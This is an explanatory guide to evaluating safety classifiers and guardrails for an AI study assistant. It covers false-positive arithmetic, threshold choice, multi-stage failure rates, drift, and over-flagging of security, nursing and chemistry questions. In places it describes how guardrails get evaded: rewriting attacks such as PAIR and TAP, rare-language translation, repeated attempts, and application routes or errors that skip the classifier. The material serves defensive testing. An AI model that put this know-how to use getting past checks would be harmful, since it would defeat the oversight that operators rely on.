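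At a base rate this low, better detection hardly improves precision. Catching all 100 harmful messages would raise the study assistant's precision from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one false alarm per thousand harmless messages.

Low precision matters most to the people who act on flags. Spending a minute on each of the 2,093 daily flags would take about 35 hours of staff time a day. A flagged message is still about 45 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, so a flag is a reasonable trigger for a second automatic check.

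### How false alarms add up

If a classifier has a 2% false-positive rate per message and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless ten-message conversations would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.98¹⁰). That would be about 1,800 of the study assistant's 10,000 daily conversations.

Real errors tend to cluster within conversations, which reduces the number of conversations affected. The classifier's 2,000 or so false flags a day would be spread across about 2,000 conversations if none got more than one, but only 200 if it flagged every message in 2% of conversations and none elsewhere.

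A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a tenth of conversations are about subjects like toxicology, and the classifier wrongly flags 15.5% of messages in those conversations and 0.5% in the rest. The average is still 2%. About 12.5% of all conversations now contain a false flag, down from 18%, but the share is 81% for conversations on sensitive subjects and 5% for the others.

The conversation-level false-positive rate measures this directly. It may rise once the classifier starts blocking messages, because a student whose question it blocks will often send a similar one, which the classifier may well flag too.

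The same arithmetic applies when a gateway splits a long text into pieces and blocks the whole request if the classifier flags any of them. A textbook chapter of 95,000 characters makes ten pieces of 9,500. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, the gateway would block 18% of harmless chapters this long and 55% of harmless files with 40 pieces. Blocking only 1% of the harmless ten-piece chapters would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per piece.

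Pieces of one chapter share a subject, so false alarms on them cluster too. A vendor may also have measured its false-positive rate on short prompts, so the rate may not apply to pages of notes. It is therefore better to send whole harmless files through the gateway and count how many it blocks. Wang and colleagues found that guards that examine keywords or segments tended to raise more false alarms than guards that read both sides of a dialogue. The guards also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that examining fragments causes false alarms.

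### A false-positive rate belongs to a set of messages

Chang and colleagues also ran three existing products on their 1,000 harmless prompts. The false-positive rate was 0.6% for Meta's first Prompt Guard, 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In Waibl and colleagues' test, by contrast, the median dedicated detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

The prompts help explain the low rates. Chang and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 to generate "legal and unharmful" prompts, one of which asks for an email to a professor requesting a homework extension. A hundred of the prompts add a harmless role, such as a museum curator planning an activity for schoolchildren. Students send messages like these, but they also paste in lecture notes, make typing mistakes and ask about poisons.

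The 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 also comes from a single false alarm in 1,000 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.56%. On the study assistant's traffic, that would mean between 3 and 560 false flags a day, even if students' messages were just like the test prompts.

Llama Guard 4 did worse on other harmless inputs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two such words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite, another guard model, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports false-positive rates of 7%, 24% and 5% for Llama Guard 4 on three parts of a robustness test.

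These differences in false-positive rate can determine whether a product is usable. In Chang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 caught 67.6% of one set of jailbreak prompts. At that detection rate, if 0.1% of all prompts were jailbreaks, about 40% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 1% with a false-positive rate of 7%.

Prompts written to provoke unnecessary refusals don't always cause many false alarms. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 2.20% of prompts from OR-Bench, a set of this kind, and 1.37% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval.

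The mix of easy and hard harmless cases in a test can change a detector's measured precision. Abbasi and colleagues studied a detector with a precision of 7.6% when 2% of agent sessions contained an attack. Changing only the share of hard harmless sessions made its precision range from 3.9% to 11.7%.

Published descriptions of defences often omit the information needed to judge their false-positive rates. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six defences and found a usable false-positive rate for only three, each measured under different conditions. A company should ask vendors which harmless messages they used to measure their rate and how many there were.

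### Sampling live traffic

The most relevant harmless messages come from the company's own users. The evaluator can collect them by running the classifier in log-only mode, where it scores every message but the application doesn't act on the scores. If the company already has a classifier that blocks messages, it can keep that one running while logging the new one's scores.

1. Log scores for at least a full week, and repeat this during exams, when students' questions change.
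2. Draw random samples separately from the flagged messages, from those just below the threshold, and from the rest.
3. Mix the samples and label them in the same way as the test set.
4. Multiply the harmful share of each sample by the number of messages in its group.

Here are invented results for one week.

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
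| Flagged | 14,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 630 |
| Just below the threshold | 35,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 35 |
| All others | 651,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 700,000 | 4,000 | 46 | 665 |

The estimated base rate is 665 out of 700,000, or 0.095%. The precision is 4.5%, and the false-positive rate is 13,370 out of 699,335, or 1.9%.

The detection rate looks like 95% (630 out of 665), but this estimate is very unreliable because finding no harmful messages in a sample of 2,000 is consistent with up to about 1,200 among the other 651,000. With 1,200 more harmful messages, the detection rate would be only 34% and the base rate 0.27%, while the false-positive rate would still be 1.9%. Live traffic is therefore good for measuring false alarms, but the detection rate has to come from the test set of known attacks. A second, unrelated classifier can help find some of the missed messages if the evaluator samples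 the messages it flags as a separate group.

Small labelling errors can greatly distort the estimated base rate when harmful messages are this rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, had two people check 200 supposedly harmless prompts, and they disagreed about one. If labellers made mistakes at that rate here, they would wrongly call about ten of the 2,000 "other" messages harmful. Scaled up, those ten would add more than 3,000 nonexistent attacks and raise the estimated base rate from 0.1% to over 0.5%. Someone should recheck every message that a labeller calls harmful, especially in the largest group.

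The sample also has to be large. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports no false alarms in 125 harmless prompts for several models. But the 95% confidence interval extends to a false alarm rate of 2.9%, which would mean about 2,900 false flags a day for the study assistant.

### Choosing a threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms the company would accept to prevent one miss. Suppose the evaluator has three candidate thresholds, with invented figures for each. The detection rates come from the test set, the false-positive rates come from live traffic, and the base rate is 0.1%.

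| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 |
| Middle | 85% | 0.5% | 15 | 500 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 25 more harmful messages and adds 400 false alarms, or 16 per extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches 10 more and adds about 1,500 false alarms, or about 150 per extra catch. If the company thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, it should choose the middle threshold. The low threshold makes sense only if a miss is worse than 150 false alarms, and the high threshold only if a miss is less bad than 16.

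In general, the company wants the threshold with the lowest expected cost per message:

b × (1 − d) × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × f × cost of a false alarm

A false alarm does much less harm when it is only logged than when it blocks a student, so the study assistant could use the low threshold for logging and the high one for blocking. Missing a request for help with plagiarism is also less serious than missing a request for help with hurting someone, so categories with separate scores should have separate thresholds.

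A vendor's default threshold reflects someone else's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) concludes that detectors tend to favor high detection, which suggests too many false alarms for a company that sees few attacks. But defaults can also be too lenient. In *From Detection to Decision*, two versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds.

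A threshold can also stop working when the vendor retrains the model. *PIDS-Bench* trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and used the same rule to choose the best threshold for each version. The five versions performed about equally well, but their thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a company should choose its threshold again after every update.

An evaluator can set the threshold from the logged scores without labeling any messages. If the threshold is the score that only 0.5% of all messages exceed, the false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.5%, because harmful messages are rare. A small set of harmless messages would give an unreliable threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues note that a threshold set for 5% false positives on 200 prompts could give about 9% by chance. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on one or two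 messages in a set of 1,000.

Other detectors besides MTK also raised too many false alarms on real users' messages when their thresholds were set on Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, on WildChat, false-positive rates at these thresholds exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and guarded model. Removing WildChat messages with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so jailbreak attempts in the data don't explain the excess. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' messages worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

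Correcting the threshold lowers the detection rate. For Llama-3, MTK's average detection rate fell from 93% with the threshold set on Dolly to 74% with the one set on ToxicChat. With thresholds set for 1% false positives on real users' messages, none of the detectors that read a model's internal signals averaged more than 42%. These are research detectors, but a company that checks only a vendor's detection rate could likewise overestimate how many jailbreaks the product will catch at an acceptable false-positive rate.

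### Groups the classifier may over-flag

A classifier with an overall false alarm rate of 2% can have a much higher rate for some users. The best evidence concerns people who write about security. *PIDS-Bench* includes 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behavior of AI models. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of them, Llama Guard 3 1B 18.0%, a detector from ProtectAI 21.6%, and DeBERTa-PI 80.4%.

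A detector that the researchers trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of the security-related ones from public collections. If 3% of the study assistant's messages were like those security-related prompts, the overall false-positive rate would be about 2.1%, and those messages would cause 44% of the false alarms.

Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this. About a third of the harmless security-related prompts scored above 0.9, and the false-alarm rate on the public prompts stayed at about 23% or higher at every threshold that kept the detector's overall performance high. Vocabulary seems to be part of the cause, since a simple keyword filter that caught only 3.5% of attacks flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts.

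Adding 419 harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. If a vendor claims to have fixed a problem with security questions, the company should test that claim on its own students' questions.

On other subjects, two of the researchers' detectors flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, though the rate for one of them varied widely between training runs. The same two flagged at most 0.2% of ordinary medical questions, which is reassuring for health workers. But these detectors look for injected instructions. A harmful-content classifier might react quite differently to a nurse's question about overdoses, so the evaluator should test such questions separately.

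Fiction writers and students who use role-play have more reason to worry about false alarms. The researchers' main detector flagged 59.1% of the security-related prompts from public collections that contained phrases such as "act as" or "imagine you are", or explicit commands to run something, compared with 24.7% of the others. Chang and colleagues' system flagged a harmless prompt in which a software engineer asks for a debugging exercise for interns. It had matched the prompt to a "Coding Mentor" role-play in a public jailbreak collection, although the published excerpt of that role-play contains only an instruction to tutor people in programming.

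*PIDS-Bench* covers only English, so it can't measure false alarms on messages in less common languages. Attackers translate requests into rare languages to get past safeguards, and a classifier trained on those attacks might flag harmless messages just because they are in the same languages. To check this, the evaluator can have fluent speakers translate a few hundred harmless messages and compare the classifier's verdicts on each original and its translation.

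For groups already in the traffic, flag rates in the logs are a quick first check for false alarms. Harmful messages are so rare that a group's flag rate is usually close to its false-positive rate. If the classifier flags 2% of all messages but 12% of those from nursing students, someone should read a sample of the nursing flags to see whether they are mistakes. The sample should include many students, since one person asking about the same case all evening could produce most of the flags.

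Raising the threshold for an over-flagged course would help its students but also let through more harmful requests from anyone with access to that course. The company could instead keep the threshold and respond less strictly to flags, for example by sending flagged nursing questions to a second classifier before blocking them.

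## Testing the full application and reporting the result

Suppose the study assistant's classifier misses 20% of the harmful messages in a test. The application fails on one of these messages only if the model complies and its answer passes the output check.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the model complies with 30% of harmful requests, and the output check misses 25% of harmful answers. Multiplying the three rates gives a failure rate of 1.5% (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25).

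That calculation assumes the stages fail independently, so a message that gets past the input check is no more likely than any other to get past the model and the output check. In practice, a disguise that hides a request's purpose from one stage may hide it from all three. If the model complies with 60% of the messages the input check missed, and the output check misses 50% of the resulting answers, the failure rate is 6%.

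| Out of 1,000 harmful messages | Independent stages | Missed messages are harder for every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the input check | 200 | 200 |
| Missed, and the model complies | 60 | 120 |
| Missed, and the answer also passes the output check | 15 | 60 |

Both columns fit the same three overall rates. In the second column, the model could comply with 120 of the 200 missed messages and 180 of the 800 flagged ones, which is still 30% of all messages. The output check could then miss 60 of the 120 answers to missed messages and 15 of the other 180, which is still 25% of the 300 answers. Given only these three rates, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 7.5%.

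At 100 harmful messages a day, one column works out to one or two harmful answers a day and the other to six. To find out which estimate is closer to the real number, the evaluator has to send the same messages through all the stages.

1. Set up a test copy of the application with the live model, system prompt and settings, but switch every check to log-only mode. Each message then reaches the model and the output check even if the input check flags it.
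2. Send the held-back attacks and their harmless partners, and record the verdict at each stage.
3. Have people label the answers under the company's policy without seeing the verdicts. An answer that gives no real help doesn't count as a failure, even if the model appears to comply.
4. Count the harmful answers that no check flagged.
5. Repeat a sample with blocking switched on, to confirm that the live application does what the logs predict.

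Testers can also see from the logs what each check contributes. If the output check flags 75% of harmful answers and the input check had already flagged nearly all the messages that led to those answers, the output check adds cost and delay but little protection.

Each extra check can also block more of students' harmless messages. Suppose the input check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, the model wrongly refuses 1%, and the output check wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers. If these errors are independent, about 1.8% of harmless messages get no useful answer, or roughly 1,800 a day. The company would greatly underestimate this rate if it looked only at the input check's 0.5% false-positive rate.

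### Pipeline tests with input and output checks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested six filters on prompts and five of those filters on the models' answers as well. The tests used 417 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks and ten attack methods against seven models.

Its results for Mistral-7B help show whether the two checks miss the same attacks. The model complied with 85% to 98% of the prompts from the three attacks below, so most of its answers were harmful. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt, and ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it inside another task. The fourth column is the product of the two miss rates.

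| Attack and filter | Missed at input | Missed at output | Missed at both, if independent | Missed at both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| TAP, OpenAI Moderation | 29% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM, OpenAI Moderation | 66% | 41% | 27% | 25% |
| PAIR, Llama Guard | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| TAP, Llama Guard | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM, Llama Guard | 15% | 13% | 2% | 7% |

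In five of the six rows, the two checks missed the same attack more often than they would if their errors were independent. On TAP, OpenAI's service flagged 34% of all answers but almost none of the answers to prompts it had missed, so the output check reduced the misses only from 29% to 28%. Some other figures in the study's tables are impossible, such as 8% of prompts passing the input check but 21% passing both checks, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single number.

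A model can instead be less likely to comply with prompts that the input check misses. Mistral-7B complied with about 94% of the ReNeLLM prompts that OpenAI's service flagged, but only about 80% of those the service missed. A heavier disguise may also make a request harder for the model to follow. Assuming that the model's compliance is independent of the input check therefore doesn't always make the failure rate look too low.

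The study's "pass rate" is the share of prompts that neither check flagged, including those the model refused, so it isn't the application's failure rate. With OpenAI's filter and Llama-2-7B as the target, 40% of prompts from the DrAttack attack passed. But only 14% of the DrAttack prompts succeeded without a filter, so the application's failure rate with the filter can't be above 14%.

The study concludes that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack tested. Prompt Guard's results don't support this, because it also flagged every harmless prompt. OpenAI's o3, a general model used as a judge, is better evidence. It let through at most 9% of the prompts from any attack and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts about similar topics. It also took about seven seconds per exchange, which many students would find too slow.

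### What an output check adds

Chang and colleagues measured how often an output check catches jailbreaks that the input check missed. They used only jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, an older model they chose for its weak safeguards. The last column follows from the other two.

| System | Missed at input | Share of those caught at output | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
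| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 35.2% |
| GuardrailAgent, their own system | 13.7% | 15.9% | 11.5% |

Each of the three output checks caught less than a sixth of the harmful answers that reached it. An evaluator who assumed they caught 75% would greatly underestimate the failure rate.

AutoDefense, which checks only answers, caught 47.3%. This figure isn't comparable with the third column because it covers the answers to all the jailbreaks, including those an input check would have stopped. Each of the other systems used the same product or framework for both checks. A product from another vendor might miss different jailbreaks, and the evaluator can test this by running it on the answers already in the log.

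An output check can also improve the input check. When GuardrailAgent's output check catches an attack that its input check missed, it adds the prompt to a store of known jailbreaks. The store started empty, and the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The rate rose much more slowly for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more than those built from a fixed template. The two checks together cost about $0.009 and took about ten seconds per message. For the study assistant, they would cost about $900 a day.

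An output check may need the question to classify a short answer such as "Yes, it would." The second stage of Anthropic's newer system can evaluate an answer together with the conversation before it. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, a rate that would produce about 50 flags a day for the study assistant.

Anthropic's first version raised refusals by only 0.38% on live conversations, but Sharma and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On chemistry questions from MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, the rate was 1.50%. If 1% of the study assistant's messages were like the GPQA questions, those messages alone would cause about 260 false flags a day. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry.

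### Users who keep trying

A per-message failure rate understates the risk from someone who tries repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 78% |
| 6% | 46% | 95% | almost 100% |

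Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier usually gives the same text the same score, so resending an identical message may achieve nothing, although the model's answer can still vary. Retries also help very little if the 6% is an average over a few requests that nearly always succeed and many that never do. But a person learns from each refusal, and attackers who revise their prompts in response to a filter's verdicts succeed far more often. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* reports a rise from 28.4% to 88.3% in one preliminary test.

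The evaluator can measure the effect of persistence by giving skilled testers up to 20 attempts at each request and reporting the share of requests that succeed by the first, fifth and twentieth attempt. The testers should work under the same limits as real users, because a limit on flagged attempts can matter more than a small improvement in detection.

In the application with the 6% failure rate, 6 of every 100 attempts produce a harmful answer, one of the checks flags 86, and the model refuses the other 8. If the company suspends an account at its third flag and the attempts are independent, a user has about an 18% chance of getting a harmful answer before being suspended, however many messages they send.

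The same limit could suspend honest students. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, a student who sends 840 messages in a term has about a 79% chance of getting at least three false flags. If the count restarts every day and each student sends ten messages a day, the limit would wrongly suspend only about one student a week across the whole application. A toxicology student's false flags would come much closer together, so the company should first test the rule on the logged histories of harmless users. A short pause would also do less damage than a suspension.

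Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describes a 2026 mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Building on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Vassilev argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI system disregard them. The result presumably applies only to systems that still do useful work, since a system that refused every message would give no harmful answers.

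The proof is about whether such a prompt exists. It gives no method for finding one and, as Help Net Security describes it, no estimate of how many there are or how long a search would take. Two products could both be breakable in this sense, even if a student could break one in ten minutes and a team of experts would need several months to break the other. The proof is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises complete protection, but it doesn't help a company choose between products.

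Vassilev's practical aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant adversarial testing, regular updates, and plans for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Evaluators can support the adversarial testing by recording how many attempts and hours each successful attack took, how skilled the testers were, and what they knew about the checks.

### Time-outs, errors and routes that skip the classifier

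If 0.5% of calls to the classifier time out or return an error, 500 of the study assistant's daily messages get no verdict. The application can let those messages through ("failing open"), including any attacks among them, or block them all ("failing closed"). Failing closed would block about 500 harmless messages a day, as many as a classifier with a 0.5% false-positive rate would flag.

Real errors are rarely random. If they were, failing open would leave only about one harmful message unchecked every two days. But an hour-long outage would affect about 4,200 messages at once, and some errors happen every time a message has a particular feature, such as a file over the length limit. A user who noticed such a feature could use it to avoid the classifier altogether.

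AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), a set of podcast notes, recommends that the application stop safely and log the failure. Stopping is sensible for a brief error, but in a long outage during exams it would leave every student without the assistant. The company could instead retry once and then fall back on a small downloadable classifier, as long as the evaluator has tested that classifier too.

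The evaluator should cause each kind of failure on the test copy and record what the student receives.

- The classifier responds too late, or not at all.
- The classifier returns a server error, or refuses the call because the company has exceeded its rate limit.
- A general model used as a judge writes a refusal or an unreadable answer instead of a verdict.
- The input check works, but the output check fails while the model's answer is already appearing on the screen.

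Some requests may reach the model without passing through the classifier. The main chat page might call the classifier while an older mobile app, an overnight job that summarizes notes, or the feature that titles chats calls the model directly. AI in Testing Daily, a podcast, advises checking that nothing can call the model without going through the safety gateway. Podcast notes are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the check is easy. The tester picks a sentence that the classifier reliably flags, sends it through every feature, and checks the log for a flag from each one.

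Comparing daily totals also helps. If the model's vendor bills for 104,000 calls and the classifier's log contains 100,000, someone should find out where the other 4,000 came from. They may be harmless retries or the extra calls an agent makes, but they may also come from a forgotten feature.

### How much a small test can show

If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials would be about 4.8% (0.97¹⁰⁰). When no trial fails, the usual shortcut for the upper limit on the failure rate is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives 3% for 100 trials and 1% for 300. The Wilson interval, which Waibl and colleagues use, gives a higher limit of 3.7% for 100 trials because it allows for error in both directions.

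When failures do occur, a small sample may not distinguish a good result from a poor one. Three failures in 200 trials is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 4.3%. Twelve failures in 200 is a rate of 6%, with an interval from 3.5% to 10.2%. The intervals overlap, even though the second rate is four times the first.

These intervals assume independent trials, so they are too narrow for a test with several versions of each request. The factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance is the design effect. For groups of equal size:

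design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same request. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

*BELLS-O*'s own jailbreak set has 6,406 prompts from 720 base requests, or about 8.9 versions of each. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 3.4, so the set provides about as much information as 1,900 independent prompts. Waibl and colleagues measured a design effect of 1.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation depends on the test set and the product, so it's better to measure it than to assume it.

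A simple way to allow for the correlation is to resample whole requests. If a test has 200 base requests in five versions each, a program draws 200 of the base requests at random, allowing repeats, and includes all five versions each time a request is drawn. It recalculates the failure rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If 60 of the 1,000 prompts failed, an interval that ignored the grouping would run from 4.7% to 7.6%. With a correlation of 0.3, it would run from about 4.2% to 8.6%.

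A confidence interval accounts only for random variation from sampling the test cases, not for attack families missing from the test, labeling mistakes, or later changes to the product.

### What to record

Published results for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard show how much a score depends on test details that people often don't report. Its false-positive rate was 0.6% in Chang and colleagues' test and 100% in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. The classifier has separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, so the two teams may have counted different labels as flags, as well as using different harmless prompts.

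Its detection rate varies almost as much. Meta reported a detection rate of 21.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reported 86.9% at the same false-positive rate, apparently for the same version, using jailbreak templates that people had shared online and harmless messages from WildChat.

To make a result reproducible, the evaluator should record at least the following.

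| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Classifier version and settings | Include the policy, the categories switched on, and the labels that count as a flag |
| Test dates | Give the first and last day of testing |
| Threshold | Say which data the evaluator used to choose it |
| Fields sent | List the messages, documents and answers the classifier received, and how the gateway split them |
| The rest of the application | Give the model version, system prompt and output check, and say what happens after a flag or an error |
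| Labelling policy | State whether the test scores intent or form, who labelled the messages, and how often they disagreed |
| Test messages | Count base requests and versions separately, and give their sources and dates |
| Attempts | Give the number allowed per request, and say what the testers knew about the checks |
| Missing verdicts | Count them, and say whether the application blocked those messages |

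The result can be short, as in this invented example for the study assistant: "In tests from March 2 to 13, 12 of 200 disguised harmful requests got a harmful answer on the first attempt (6%, 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%), and 50 did within 20 attempts. The application rejected 36 of 2,000 harmless student messages (1.8%, interval 1.3% to 2.5%). We did not test images or tasks split across accounts."

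The evaluator should add separate figures for each attack family, for whole conversations and for split tasks.

### When to test again

An unchanged classifier's detection rate can fall because attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

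The dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and added a different harmful request to each. The study therefore shows how one site's favourites changed, but not exactly what attackers sent to any real product. It also leaves out multi-turn attacks and attackers who try to evade the detector, so a deployed classifier could get worse faster than the study suggests.

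Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts worked as well as retraining it on human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. This worked because attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most new ones while they still resembled older ones. Piet and colleagues expect this method to fail when a completely new kind of attack appears.

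For that case, they built a second method that looks for reusable jailbreaks. When a message draws a harmful answer, a program separates the wrapper from the request and tries the wrapper on ten other harmful requests using a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the program treats the wrapper as a jailbreak. This method missed 4.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It was less accurate than the retrained detector, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed.

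A company that rents a classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can test for changes in the product and in attackers' methods. The monthly rerun of the same few hundred requests can reveal a change in the product. Detecting a change in attackers' methods takes a new set of recent attacks every few months, because the attacks in the monthly set stay the same. With 300 independent attacks, a rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% would be easy to notice, because the evaluator would see about 16 misses instead of one or none.

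Some changes call for a new test straight away:

- a new version of the classifier or the model, since a more compliant model can raise the failure rate even if the classifier is unchanged
- a different threshold, system prompt, gateway or conversation window
- a new feature that lets students upload other kinds of file or lets the assistant use more tools
- a new group of users, such as a medical school
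- a successful attack on the live application

After a small change, it may be enough to send a few hundred messages through the full application. The evaluator should repeat the whole test if the failure rate is clearly outside the interval from the previous test, or if the change affects which fields the classifier receives.
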